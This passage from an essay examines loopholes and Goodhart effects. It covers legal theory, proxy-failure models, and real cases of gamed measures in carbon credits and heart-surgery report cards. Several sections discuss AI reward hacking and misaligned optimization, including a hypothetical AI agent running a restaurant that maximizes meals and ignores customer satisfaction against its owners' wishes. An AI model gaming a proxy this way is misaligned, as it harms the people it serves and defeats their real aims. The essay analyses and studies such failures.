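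Katz's second kind of case comes from dictatorships. In the early 1980s, Poles protested against the suppression of the trade union Solidarity by walking along the main promenade during the official news broadcast with their hats on backwards. The government did not know how to respond, since it could hardly punish people for how they wore their hats. Katz and Sandroni (2022), in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it*, add that Soviet scholars sometimes circulated forbidden Western writings by publishing furious attacks that quoted them at length. A dictator is not bound by the wording of his own rules, so Katz thinks a gap between their wording and their purpose can't have protected these people.

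This shows less than Katz thinks. The mismatch theory explains how a loophole arises, but we may need a separate explanation for why the authority doesn't close it. Even a dictator governs through officials, who need rules they can apply, and a ban on backward hats would have made the Polish government look ridiculous. The Soviet censors could presumably tell easily whether a review was hostile but not whether it was sincere, which is an ordinary mismatch.

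The Polish example is more useful for showing that defeating a rule's purpose is not always wrong. The walkers defeated the government's purpose as thoroughly as they could, and most people would admire them for it. Farber, Gould and Stephenson allow for such cases in constitutional law. According to Samaha, they think judges who interpret law by its purpose should generally presume against workarounds, but they make exceptions where the formal law clearly permits the workaround and where the law it avoids serves no legitimate purpose. One of their examples is the proposal that the US Treasury get around the statutory limit on government debt by minting a trillion-dollar coin. People who think the debt limit serves no good purpose will not much mind if the coin defeats it.

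In Katz's third kind of case, there is no authority. Katz admits that when he wants to deceive someone, he would rather mislead them than lie, and that he feels better doing so. Neither fear of the law nor a legislature's bad drafting explains this preference. If misleading is less wrong than lying, as Green argues, then Katz is choosing the lesser wrong, and a theory of loopholes has nothing to explain. But if misleading is just as wrong, he is using the narrow wording of "don't lie" to quiet his conscience. He is then exploiting a mismatch between a moral rule and its purpose, even though nobody enacted the rule.

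### The killer amendment

Katz sketches his own theory in *The Real Reason for Loopholes* (2011), starting with voting. Legislators sometimes kill a popular bill by amending it into something a majority will reject. Suppose three legislators have to choose between a bill, an amended version, and the status quo, and rank them as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
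| Legislator 1 | Bill | Status quo | Amended bill |
| Legislator 2 | Amended bill | Bill | Status quo |
| Legislator 3 | Status quo | Amended bill | Bill |

If nobody proposes the amendment, the bill passes, because legislators 1 and 2 prefer it to the status quo. If somebody does, the legislature votes first on whether to amend. Legislators 2 and 3 prefer the amended bill to the original, so the amendment succeeds. In the final vote, legislators 1 and 3 choose the status quo over the amended bill. A majority preferred the original bill to the status quo, but the legislature never voted between those two.

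*Legal Loopholes and Voting Paradoxes* (2018), a blog post by John Danaher, retells an example from Katz's book *Why the Law Is So Perverse* in which everyone has sensible preferences and votes sincerely. A law school is considering a fine of €100 a day for professors who return exam marks late. Moderates want this fine but would rather have none than one of €1,000. Radicals want €1,000 but would settle for €100. Conservatives want no fine but think any fine should be high enough to work. The school's worst procrastinator proposes raising the fine to €1,000. The radicals and conservatives vote for the increase, and then the moderates and conservatives vote down the fine.

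This is a version of Condorcet's paradox, in which majorities prefer one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved a much more general result. With at least three options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless one voter dictates the outcome. One condition is that the group's ranking of two options should not depend on how anyone ranks a third.

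Katz next treats the principles behind a law as voters. Someone choosing a car may rank the models by price, by safety and by looks, and then has to combine these rankings into one decision, much as a legislature combines its members' preferences. The law of self-defense also has to combine principles, including one that lets people assert their rights against an attacker and another that forbids disproportionate harm to him. Danaher notes that the analogy is imperfect, because principles can have different weights and do not vote strategically. But if it holds well enough, a lawyer can do what the procrastinator did, and add or remove an option to change how the law treats the others. On this theory, the lawyer can do so without finding a gap between the law's wording and its purpose.

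### Making killing lawful by removing an escape

Huang (2013) points out in *Why the Law is So Perverse*, a review of Katz's book, that the book did not say precisely how Arrow's theorem produces loopholes in law. Katz and Sandroni later gave a precise result, which restates a theorem that the economist Amartya Sen proved in 1971. They treat a legal system as a function that takes any set of options a person might face and picks out one or more as lawful. They then define two ways to manipulate it.

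- Manipulation by contraction means making an unlawful option lawful by removing other options, while at least one of the options that were already lawful remains available.
- Manipulation by expansion means making an unlawful option lawful by adding other options.

The theorem is that a legal system is immune to both if and only if it amounts to maximizing a single ranking. This means that every possible option can be given a score so that, whatever options a person faces, the lawful ones are exactly those with the highest score among them.

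A single ranking gives immunity to both expansion and contraction. If an option is unlawful in a small set, something in that set outscores it and will still outscore it after someone adds more options, so expansion fails. If someone instead removes options but leaves one that had the top score, any option that is lawful in the smaller set must score at least as high as that one. It therefore had the top score in the larger set too and was already lawful there, so contraction also fails. Sen's work shows the converse, that any system immune to both must come from a ranking.

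Self-defense law fails the test, at least where people have a duty to retreat if they safely can. Someone under deadly attack may be able to kill the attacker, let himself be killed, or escape. The law allows him to escape or to die, but not to kill. If he can't escape, the law allows him to kill. Dying was lawful before and is still available, so this is manipulation by contraction. No ranking could produce these verdicts, because it would have to score killing and dying equally when there is no escape, since both are lawful, and score dying higher when there is one, since dying is lawful and killing isn't.

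In Danaher's version of the case, a man named Samson hunts down the robbers who assaulted his family. He provokes them into what looks like a lethal attack and, when he can no longer escape, kills one of them. Under the simple rule, Samson has arranged to commit a lawful killing, though real legal systems have further rules about people who provoke attacks.

Land law provides an example of expansion. An owner fraudulently sells the same land three times. The first buyer forgets to record his purchase in the land register. The second knows about the first but records his own purchase. The third then records his, without checking the register or knowing about the first. In a dispute between two of them, the first buyer beats the second, who acted in bad faith. The second beats the third, because he recorded earlier. The third beats the first, who never recorded. Suppose the first buyer would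 win if all three went to court together. If the third buyer sues only the first, the first will lose unless he brings the second buyer into the case.

Katz and Sandroni argue that no reasonable legal system could avoid all such maneuvers. Suppose a gang orders a man to help rob a bank. The law excuses him for helping if they threaten him with severe pain, but not if they threaten only to destroy his manuscript. If he has to choose between the pain and losing the manuscript, and nobody else is affected, the law leaves the choice to him. No consistent ranking fits all three judgments, because it would have to rate helping with the robbery equal to suffering the pain, and suffering the pain equal to losing the manuscript, but losing the manuscript above helping with the robbery. To make the ranking consistent, the law would have to ignore how severe the threat was or tell him which of his own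 losses to prefer.

Lawmakers can try to block manipulation by taking earlier options into account, for example by keeping a killing unlawful if the killer could have escaped earlier. But then people have a reason to plan earlier still, and lawmakers have to extend the rule further back. A rule with no time limit would also punish the wrong people. Katz and Sandroni describe a criminal who threatens to reveal a victim's secrets unless she opens her safe. She destroys the key, and he turns violent in his rage. Because she could have opened the safe earlier, when killing him would have been unlawful, such a rule would forbid her to kill him now, however badly he was about to hurt her. Katz and Sandroni prove that a law blocks every such maneuver only if each act is either always lawful or always unlawful, whatever the alternatives.

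### A single ranking can still have loopholes

Some moral theories do maximize a single ranking. Utilitarianism, as usually understood, permits only the options that produce the most well-being. If the theorem applies to moral permissions as it does to legal ones, such a theory has no loopholes of Samson's kind. Katz and Sandroni do not draw this inference. In a brief discussion of religion, personal morality, autocracy and voting, they say only that their idea about law "may have a direct counterpart in non-legal domains". But the inference is short, because the theorem concerns any function that sorts options into permitted and forbidden, and its proof doesn't rely on anything specific to law.

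The immunity has a limit. Suppose a doctor can save ten people, seven or three, and her theory requires her to save as many as possible. If she smashes the equipment she needs to save the ten, the theory will permit her to save seven, which it forbade a moment ago. Katz and Sandroni do not count this as contraction, because no option that was permitted before is still available. Smashing the equipment still seems to make a forbidden act permissible, but the theory forbids the smashing itself, because it leaves her able to save at most seven people instead of ten. Samson's position is different if every step he takes, including going to the park, is lawful when he takes it.

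The result also depends on describing the options consistently. Huang recounts Sen's example of a guest who loves cake but thinks it rude to take the biggest slice. Offered a small slice or a medium one, she takes the small one. When her host remembers that he also has a large slice, she takes the medium one. This looks like manipulation by expansion if the medium slice is described the same way both times, but her ranking is steady if we describe it as "the biggest slice" in the first case and "not the biggest slice" in the second. A lawyer could likewise describe what Samson did as "killing after arranging to have no escape" and treat it as a different act from ordinary self-defense. The law could then forbid it and still allow ordinary self-defense without inconsistency.

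More importantly, a rule can be immune to these maneuvers and still rely on a bad measure. The fund's survival count is a single number, and a rule that told hospitals to maximize it would pass Katz and Sandroni's test, because nobody could make a lower count acceptable by adding or removing options. But B's managers and C's doctors could still raise the count without helping anyone, because it leaves out most of what the fund cares about. Their loopholes come from this mismatch between the count and the fund's aims, which the theorem does not address. So Katz went too far in *A Theory of Loopholes* when he claimed that most loopholes have nothing to do with rules that cover too much or too little. His later paper with Sandroni more modestly presents the new account as a complement to the standard one.

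### Do people who use loopholes deserve blame?

Katz concludes that lawyers need not feel bad about exploiting loopholes. Huang quotes him as writing that criticizing them for it is "like calling a chess player unethical for making a strategic sacrifice". He reasons partly that loopholes are logically unavoidable. He also argues that the parliamentarian who uses a killer amendment has not thwarted anyone's real wishes. A majority preferred the bill to the status quo, but another majority preferred the amended bill to the original, and a third preferred the status quo to the amended bill. None of these majorities has a better claim than the others to express what the legislature wanted.

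Critics question whether loopholes are unavoidable. Levmore, in *Public Choice and Law's Either/Or Inclination*, suggests that a single decision-maker could avoid inconsistency by assigning points to the options, even if a group could not. He also complains that Katz's theory makes no predictions, because it doesn't specify when the law will fail to be perverse. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Why Is Law Perverse?* that a weighted average of people's utilities combines their preferences perfectly well. This average violates Arrow's condition about third options, but Hanson thinks that only shows the condition is misleading. And since people use several criteria for almost every decision, he does not see how multiple criteria could explain why law is more perverse than the rest of life.

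They are right that a scoring system would be consistent. But in the bank robbery example, a law that scored every option could not both excuse the man under threat of pain and leave him free to choose between his own losses. Katz can therefore still make the weaker claim that no legal system worth having is free of loopholes.

Even that claim does not excuse the people who use loopholes. Any workable system of trust leaves opportunities for betrayal, and we still blame people who take them. Katz's argument about the legislature's wishes is better, but it works only where there is no fact about what the rule-makers wanted. The land case may be like that. As Katz and Sandroni say, if the law lets the first buyer win when all three appear, it is hard to see what purpose he defeats by making sure that they do.

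It is much less convincing about Samson. Ferzan (2012), in *Why the Law Is So Perverse*, another review of Katz's book, argues that the duty to retreat is part of a more general moral principle, not an unrelated option that happens to disturb a ranking. The principle is that even an innocent defender may kill only when it is necessary. Someone who contrives to have no escape makes it possible to kill when he didn't need to, so he is evading the reason for the rule, as the mismatch theory would predict. Ferzan seems right. The law's verdicts on killing, dying and escaping do not form a ranking, but it is clear enough that the law was meant to prevent unnecessary deaths.

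The comparison with chess also fails because chess players agree to rules that allow clever sacrifices, and the loser loses only the game. The robber in the park did not agree that Samson could kill him if Samson arranged the right circumstances, and B's patients did not agree to compete for places in a scheme that rewarded the hospital for refusing them. Even if the fund's purposes were too confused for anyone to say what B's managers had defeated, those patients could still blame the managers for leaving them to die.

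## What happens to a value when its measure is maximised?

Hospital B's managers chose whom to refuse, but a value can also be harmed when nobody intends it. Suppose hospital A's managers try to raise their count of 94 survivors as far as it will go. They sincerely believe that survival to day 30 is what matters, and they turn nobody away. Infection control can't be improved any further, so each month they move a few more nurses from rehabilitation and home visits to the surgical ward. The count reaches 97, but more patients go home unable to climb the stairs, and some die in the third month of complications that a visiting nurse would have caught.

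A's managers are not gaming the count, because they think they are doing good. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses the term "proxy failure" for this kind of failure, in which the true value eventually falls as someone pushes a proxy towards its maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a mathematical model of it in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, with AI systems in mind. Neth applies the model to human institutions too and revises their account of when the failure happens.

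### Why the omitted features fall to their minimum

The model describes the state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature that affects how good that state is. For a hospital, these might include survival to day 30, mobility and freedom from pain. Each feature has a minimum value. A function called true utility takes the whole list and gives the value of the state, which rises whenever one feature rises and the others stay the same. The proxy is a similar function that takes only some of the features. Raising any feature uses resources, which are limited, so only states that can be reached with the available resources are feasible.

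Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if someone keeps raising the proxy until it settles at its maximum, every feature the proxy omits will be at its floor. Suppose one omitted feature is still above its floor. Lowering it slightly frees some resources without changing the proxy. Spending those resources on a measured feature raises the proxy, so the proxy was not at its maximum. The argument holds however the proxy is raised, and whether or not the person raising it knows that the omitted features exist.

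Neth illustrates the theorem with a world that has two features, *x* and *y*, which could be happiness and beauty. True utility is *x* + *y*. Neither feature can fall below zero, and a budget limits 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> to 20, so each further unit of a feature uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. The best feasible state splits the budget evenly, with *x* and *y* both about 3.32 and a total value of about 6.64.

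Now suppose beauty is hard to measure, so people maximize *x* alone, starting from a state where both features are 3. If they take resources from *y* only when they have to, they pass through states like these.

| *x* (measured) | *y* (omitted) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first the proxy works well, because the budget has some slack and *x* can rise without lowering *y*. After that, each further increase in *x* requires a larger cut in *y*. Raising *x* by the last quarter of a unit lowers *y* by two units, and the world ends up much worse off than it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar pattern in a model of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being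 of the community, but their proxy includes only the first two. Utility rises, levels off and then drops quickly, and it ends below its starting point whichever two of the four features the proxy includes.

The theorem does not establish that maximizing a proxy is harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that driving the omitted features to their floors "may not even be suboptimal". In another of Neth's examples, both features take the same resources to increase, but *y* is worth twice as much as *x*. Maximizing *y* alone drives *x* to its floor, and someone who cared about both features should do the same.

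### When is the result bad?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's answer relies on a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any level of utility, the set of states that are within the budget and reach at least that level is closed and bounded. This means roughly that nobody can keep going in one direction forever without running out of resources or falling below the chosen level. They prove that if Compactness holds, maximising an incomplete proxy will eventually push true utility down to any level, however low, provided that an omitted feature has a low enough floor.

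Neth thinks this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the floor may not be low enough for the loss of one feature to outweigh the gain in another. Compactness holds in his two-feature world, but if both features start at 2, for a total of 4, maximizing *x* alone ends at 4.25, a small improvement. Compactness is too strong because it excludes any theory on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. If no state is worse than some fixed level, the set of states at or above that level includes every state within the budget, even those where a feature is arbitrarily low, so the set is unbounded. Neth shows that this excludes cases the condition should cover by squeezing the utilities in his example into the range between 0 and 1 without changing their order. Compactness then fails, but maximizing *x* still leads to the same bad corner.

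He proposes two conditions instead. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. Maximizing the proxy then can't produce the best outcome, because it leaves every omitted feature at its floor. *Actual Balance* is stricter. It holds if some omitted feature is above its floor now and every feasible state with that feature at its floor would be worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy then makes things worse than doing nothing would. Neth's two-feature world satisfies Minimal Balance wherever it starts. It satisfies Actual Balance if both features start at 3 but not if both start at 2.

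Neth supports Minimal Balance by imagining the features as people bargaining over a fixed budget. Maximising the proxy gives the best deal to those it measures, but a reasonable settlement would not leave the others with nothing. The analogy gives the condition some support, but features, unlike people, have no claim to a share. If one of a hospital's unmeasured features is the shine on its floors, it might be right to let the floors go dull. Minimal Balance is plausible mainly because our measures are poor, so some of what we miss is likely to matter a great deal.

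He supports Actual Balance with Chesterton's Fence, the principle that people should not pull down a fence until they know why somebody put it up. He argues that the world as we find it is at least somewhat well-rounded, so we should not change it radically when we can't measure everything that matters. He gives the example of a university department that counts publications. Publishing more papers, each a little less significant, might improve its research overall, but no number of papers could make up for a complete lack of significance.

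Given the theorem, Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. If Actual Balance holds, losing some omitted feature would leave us worse off, and the theorem implies that we will lose it. The argument therefore depends on whether Actual Balance holds in a particular case, and sometimes it doesn't. In a field hospital where most of the wounded die of infection and nobody gets any rehabilitation, managers who care only about survival have very little to destroy. Hospital A is more like the world that starts at 3, because it had good rehabilitation and home visits to lose.

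In Neth's example, someone who maximizes *x* alone ends up about 2.39 short of the best possible state. Finding out and pursuing the true value is worthwhile if doing so sacrifices less value than that. Compared with doing nothing, maximizing *x* loses 1.75 from the better starting point and gains 0.25 from the worse one.

Neth's results concern where optimization eventually leads and don't show how soon the damage begins. An institution that pushes a proxy only a little may never reach the point where more optimization does harm. But the results are still a problem for anyone who makes decisions by maximizing a number, because the full list of what matters is usually too complicated to write down, and a shorter list is liable to proxy failure. Neth concludes that consequentialist decision procedures, including those of cost-benefit analysis and the effective altruism movement, are often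 self-defeating in the long run. This is an objection to a way of making decisions and doesn't show that true utility is the wrong goal, since true utility is the standard by which Neth judges that the proxy has failed.

### How rare is a safe proxy?

A proxy would be safe if raising it could never lower the true value. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls such a proxy unhackable. More exactly, a proxy is hackable if it ranks some available course of action above another and the true value ranks them in the opposite order.

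They illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is the reverse of the owner's ranking. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's ranking of two sets of rooms, though it treats some sets as equal when the owner doesn't. So a proxy can safely leave things out, roughly when all of them together matter no more than any one thing it includes.

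But this safety disappears when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one robot is certain to clean only the attic, while another has a 40% chance of cleaning all three rooms and otherwise cleans none. On average, the first scores 1 on the two-room proxy and the second scores 0.8, so the proxy ranks the first higher. But the owner values all three rooms, so the second is better, by 1.2 to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general when the available courses of action include every way of mixing actions by chance. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks them all exactly as the true value does, or if either the proxy or the true value is constant and so ranks them all equally.

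More encouragingly, they also prove that if only a finite number of courses of action are available, and these do not all amount to the same behavior, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true value and is not constant. So one way to make a proxy safer is to restrict what people may do to raise it. A contract that required hospitals to admit patients in order of need would have ruled out B's method.

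Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", because it classes a proxy as hackable even if the only conflict involves a strange plan that nobody would ever find by trying to raise the proxy. They add that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their theorem shows that the fund can't expect to find a simplified count that is safe whatever the hospitals do, but it doesn't show that the hospitals will exploit the survival count.

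### Changing the proxy, adding more, and stopping early

If every fixed proxy goes wrong eventually, one remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a feature as the utility gained by putting slightly more resources into it. In Neth's example, when *x* is 4 and *y* is 2, *y* is four times as sensitive as *x*, because a small increase in *y* takes a quarter of the resources that the same increase in *x* would. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, given Compactness and some further assumptions, people can reach the best possible state if at every step they build a new proxy from the most and least sensitive features and hold everything else constant.

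Neth objects that anyone who could do this would not need a proxy. Working out the sensitivities requires measuring every feature and its effect on true utility, and people use proxies because they can't do that. Holding the other features constant is just as demanding. The fund could tell hospital A to raise survival without making anything else worse, but A's managers would then need a list of all the other features.

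Using several measures at once is more practical. If the fund had also counted readmissions and the number of patients who could walk after three months, A's managers could not have taken so many nurses from rehabilitation without noticing the effect. Neth agrees that this can help, but a larger set of measures can still miss what nobody can measure, and the theorem applies to anything left out.

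Even a proxy that includes everything can fail if it gives the features the wrong weights. *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, a post from Dovetail Research, gives the example of an AI agent that controls a restaurant's budget. The agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but it may trade one for the other at a rate the owners would reject, and end up serving as many meals as possible with no regard for satisfaction. In Neth's two-feature world, a proxy that counts both features but gives *x* ten times the weight of *y* leads to a state worth about 5.05, which is worse than starting with 3 of each. If *x* gets 19 times the weight or more, the outcome is the same as if the proxy ignored *y* completely. The Dovetail results show only that such proxies exist, not how likely anyone is to adopt one.

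Neth's preferred remedy seems to be stopping early, which he calls "chill optimization". People pursue the best proxy they can think of until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. They don't have to measure true utility, as long as they can tell whether it is rising or falling. On the path in the table, someone who stopped as soon as the total began to fall would end up with about 6.58 out of a possible 6.64. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related result about AI agents. Under certain conditions, limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids disaster and still produces valuable results.

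Neth admits it can be hard to know when to stop. The harm may come late, as at hospital A, where patients die two months after being counted as successes. Things may also get worse for unrelated reasons, such as an epidemic, and managers might then abandon a proxy that was doing good. An institution may have legal reasons to carry on even when everyone can see the measure is failing.

Stopping early still looks like the best of these remedies because it requires the least knowledge, but it does require some source of information other than the measure. At hospital A, that source would probably be the patients, their families and the visiting nurses, who can say that things are getting worse long before anyone has designed a statistic to prove it.

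### Failure without bad faith

Neth leaves strategic behavior out of his model. The value can fall even though nobody in the model conceals anything, exploits anyone or wants it to fall. Omitting a feature that matters from the measure is only one way this can happen. Three of Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of Goodhart effect need no opponent.

The simplest form of Goodhart's law is *regressional*. Suppose the fund gives a prize to the highest-scoring of several hundred hospitals. A score reflects both good care and luck, so the winner has probably been lucky and is probably not as good as its score suggests. This may do no harm. If quality and luck are independent, both follow a bell curve, and luck has a quarter of the variance of quality, then a hospital that scores 10 points above the mean has an expected quality 8 points above the mean. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this kind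 of case benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. As the fund looks at higher scores, it can learn less from them about which of the top hospitals is best, but the expected quality of those hospitals keeps rising.

The danger is greater when the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not negligible. The top score may then belong to a hospital where a clerk typed an extra digit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which selecting harder on the measure becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful. They suggest that, for some heavy-tailed errors, selecting fewer than the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive even when the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of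 about 0.99995. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large errors are most common where the goal is low, as might happen if the worst hospitals kept the worst records. Selecting for ever higher scores then drives the goal towards its minimum.

In an *extremal* effect, pushing the measure to unusual levels creates conditions where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low when the wind is stronger than they were designed for. Something similar happened at hospital A. Across ordinary hospitals, survival and good recovery probably go together, since both depend on having enough nurses. Once a hospital has pushed survival close to its limit, the two compete for the same nurses.

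A *causal* effect occurs when people act on a measure and so change its connection to the goal. A trustee might notice that patients who go home early recover better, and urge hospitals to discharge everyone sooner. But those patients went home early because they were already recovering, so sending the others home early would not make them well.

Hospitals B and C belong to the remaining kind, the *adversarial*. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form of it the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

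If the fund's count has risen while patients are doing worse, the fund can't conclude that anyone cheated. The same figures could come from selective admissions, a clerk's mistake, or managers who believed in the count more than the trustees did. To justify an accusation, the fund would have to find out what people did, what they knew and which rules applied to them.

The managers' knowledge can also change. Suppose the visiting nurses tell A's managers about the deaths in the third month, and the managers see that they are losing more patients than they save. If they then keep the nurses where they are because the fund pays only for day 30, they are now gaming the count, even though the staff rota hasn't changed.

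## How have real measures of doing good been gamed?

People can game an institution's measure by falsifying the record, as hospital D's managers did when they listed dead patients as living. They can choose easier cases, as B's managers did with their waiting list. They can also create a problem to be paid for solving it, as a hospital would if it infected patients and then collected a fee for each one it cured. Researchers have found evidence of all three across carbon credits, the published death rates of heart surgeons and waiting times at English emergency departments, though it is often harder to say whether anyone cheated.

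### Carbon credits for destroying HFC-23

HFC-23 is a waste gas from making HCFC-22, which is used mainly as a coolant and an ingredient of non-stick plastics. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Factories usually vented the gas unless they had a reason to burn it. The treaty's Clean Development Mechanism gave factories in developing countries a reason, because projects there could earn a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that they kept out of the air. A project could sell the credit to a polluter in a richer country, who could then emit one more tonne. The purpose was to cut emissions wherever that was cheapest. Factories' HFC-23 cuts were measured by the amount of gas they destroyed, up to a baseline for each factory.

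Destroying HFC-23 cost so little that factories could profit by making more of it. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, factories could destroy the gas for less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credit prices peaked above €24 in 2008. Even at €10 a credit, a factory that made an unnecessary tonne of HFC-23 could destroy it for less than €11,700 and earn €117,000 in credits.

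The scheme's designers tried to prevent this. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) explain in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* that most factories could earn credits only up to a limit based on their past production of HCFC-22 and the amount of waste gas that came with it. Factories without several years of past production got no credits. But Schneider (2011) found in *Perverse incentives under the CDM* that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it, and that their output of HCFC-22 seemed to depend mainly on the scheme's rules. *Unchecked*, a report by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, adds that many factories made exactly the amount eligible for credits.

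The clearest evidence comes from Russia, which took part in a sister scheme called Joint Implementation. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) describes two industrial sites that each made HCFC-22 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an even more potent greenhouse gas. Two of the projects began with safeguards like those of the Clean Development Mechanism. In June 2011 they switched to new monitoring plans that lacked the safeguards and applied retroactively from the start of 2010. A third project, approved later, never had the safeguards.

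Two of the three researchers compared the projects' monitoring data with earlier levels of waste. At the first two projects, waste generation rose to unprecedented levels in the second quarter of 2011 and stayed high. The third project showed a similar rise once it could earn credits. Most of the increase was in waste per tonne of product, so higher demand for the product can't explain it. The researchers estimated that the plants received 28 to 33 million credits too many, or 66–79% of all their credits for the periods without safeguards. They had no comparison group of plants outside the scheme, but the increase occurred for both gases, at both sites, just when extra waste began to pay. Even so, Kollmuss said, "As researchers we can not prove the fraud," according to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*.

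Making the extra waste may not have broken any rule, since the new monitoring plans allowed the plants to claim credits for it. The records are more suspicious. The original project documents said the plants already burned some of their HFC-23, which would have reduced the credits they could claim. The revised documents said this was inaccurate and that the plants had burned none. The two versions contradict each other, yet a different auditing firm had confirmed each one. In some periods the plants also reported burning more HFC-23 than they had generated. These contradictions might be falsification or just very bad bookkeeping.

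The extra gas did little damage because the plants burned it, but the credits let buyers emit more. In principle Russia had to give up one of its own emission allowances for each credit it issued, but it had far more allowances than it needed, so this didn't force it to cut emissions. The people wronged were therefore mostly those who will suffer from a warmer climate, and anyone trying to sell credits for real reductions in the same market. None of them can trace their harm to a particular tonne of gas, so the wrong is easy to overlook.

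### How much good did the credits do?

The Clean Development Mechanism almost certainly still did some good, since factories destroyed a lot of gas that they would otherwise have vented. A researcher quoted by SciTechDaily says that atmospheric measurements closely matched the reductions reported under the scheme between 2005 and 2010. Such measurements can confirm that the gas did not escape, but not how much of it factories would have made without the credits.

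Munnings and colleagues compared the baselines of 12 factories, 11 in China and one in Mexico, with three guesses about what each factory would have emitted between 2006 and 2013 without the scheme. On the middle guess, the factories received credits for 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 that they would not have emitted without the scheme. But they also destroyed 5,941 tonnes without receiving credits, because the baselines stayed fixed while HCFC-22 production grew. The two errors almost cancel out, and Munnings and colleagues conclude that the projects probably had little net effect on emissions beyond what the credits allowed.

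I would not put much weight on how closely those figures match.

Excess credits outweigh uncredited destruction by 7,977 tonnes on the lowest guess, while uncredited destruction exceeds excess credits by 34,000 tonnes on the highest. The middle guess rests on one expert's suggestion about how fast emissions might grow at a single factory. A scheme can also break even overall while some participants game it, and Munnings and colleagues accept that factories had an incentive to raise their emissions in the years that would set their baselines.

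A later review by Probst, Toetzke, Kontoleon and colleagues, *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (2024), was less favorable. It combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects with 51 studies of similar work done without credits. Carbon Market Watch's *Cooking the climate books* (2024), a campaign group's summary of the review, puts the share of credits likely to represent real reductions at 68.3% for HFC-23 and 16.4% for SF6. Despite their reputation, HFC-23 projects did better than the other kinds the group lists.

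Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM: a comment*, argues that better baselines would not solve the underlying problem. Suppose a factory would emit 100 tonnes a year, or 10 with an incinerator, and its owner will build it only if he can sell credits. The board that issues credits would prefer that he not build it. But once the factory is running, the board would rather have 10 tonnes than 100, so it gives him credits for using the incinerator. The owner knows in advance that the board would not carry out a threat to withhold credits, so he builds the factory.

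Calel's argument has a gap because he counts only the factory's own emissions. If polluters elsewhere use the 90 credits to emit 90 more tonnes, the total is 100 whether or not the board pays, so the board has no reason to give in. His argument is stronger against a fund that pays for destruction without giving anyone a right to pollute. Calel still thinks such a fund may be preferable, and the fund could remove the temptation by paying only what the incinerator costs.

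The board was also tougher than Calel's model predicts. According to Carbon Market Watch (2011), it suspended the HFC-23 method in 2010 after a technical panel confirmed that the method had major loopholes. A later version assumed that waste gas was only 1% of production, while earlier versions had allowed up to 3%. New Zealand barred companies in its carbon market from using HFC-23 credits in December 2012, and the European Union did the same after April 2013. China, where most of the factories were, subsidized destruction of the gas from 2014 to 2019 and then moved towards requiring it, according to IGSD (2024), an environmental policy institute.

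### Death rates for heart surgeons

In December 1990 New York's health department began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, in which surgeons route blood around a blocked artery. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both that November. Statisticians adjusted the rates for how ill the patients had been. These "report cards" were meant to help patients find good surgeons and to press the others to improve.

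The adjustment left a loophole, because surgeons know more about their patients than the statisticians do. The records might show that two patients have diabetes but not that one has a much worse case. A surgeon who turns away patients who are sicker than they look on paper will improve her adjusted rate without operating any better.

Early studies by Hannan and colleagues (1994) and Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that report cards had greatly improved surgery in New York. But they looked only at patients who had the operation, so they couldn't rule out that surgeons were refusing the sickest. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, avoided this problem by following about 1.77 million elderly Americans admitted to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals can't easily choose who arrives with one.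 The researchers compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states, and used each patient's hospital spending in the previous year as a sign of how ill the patient already was.

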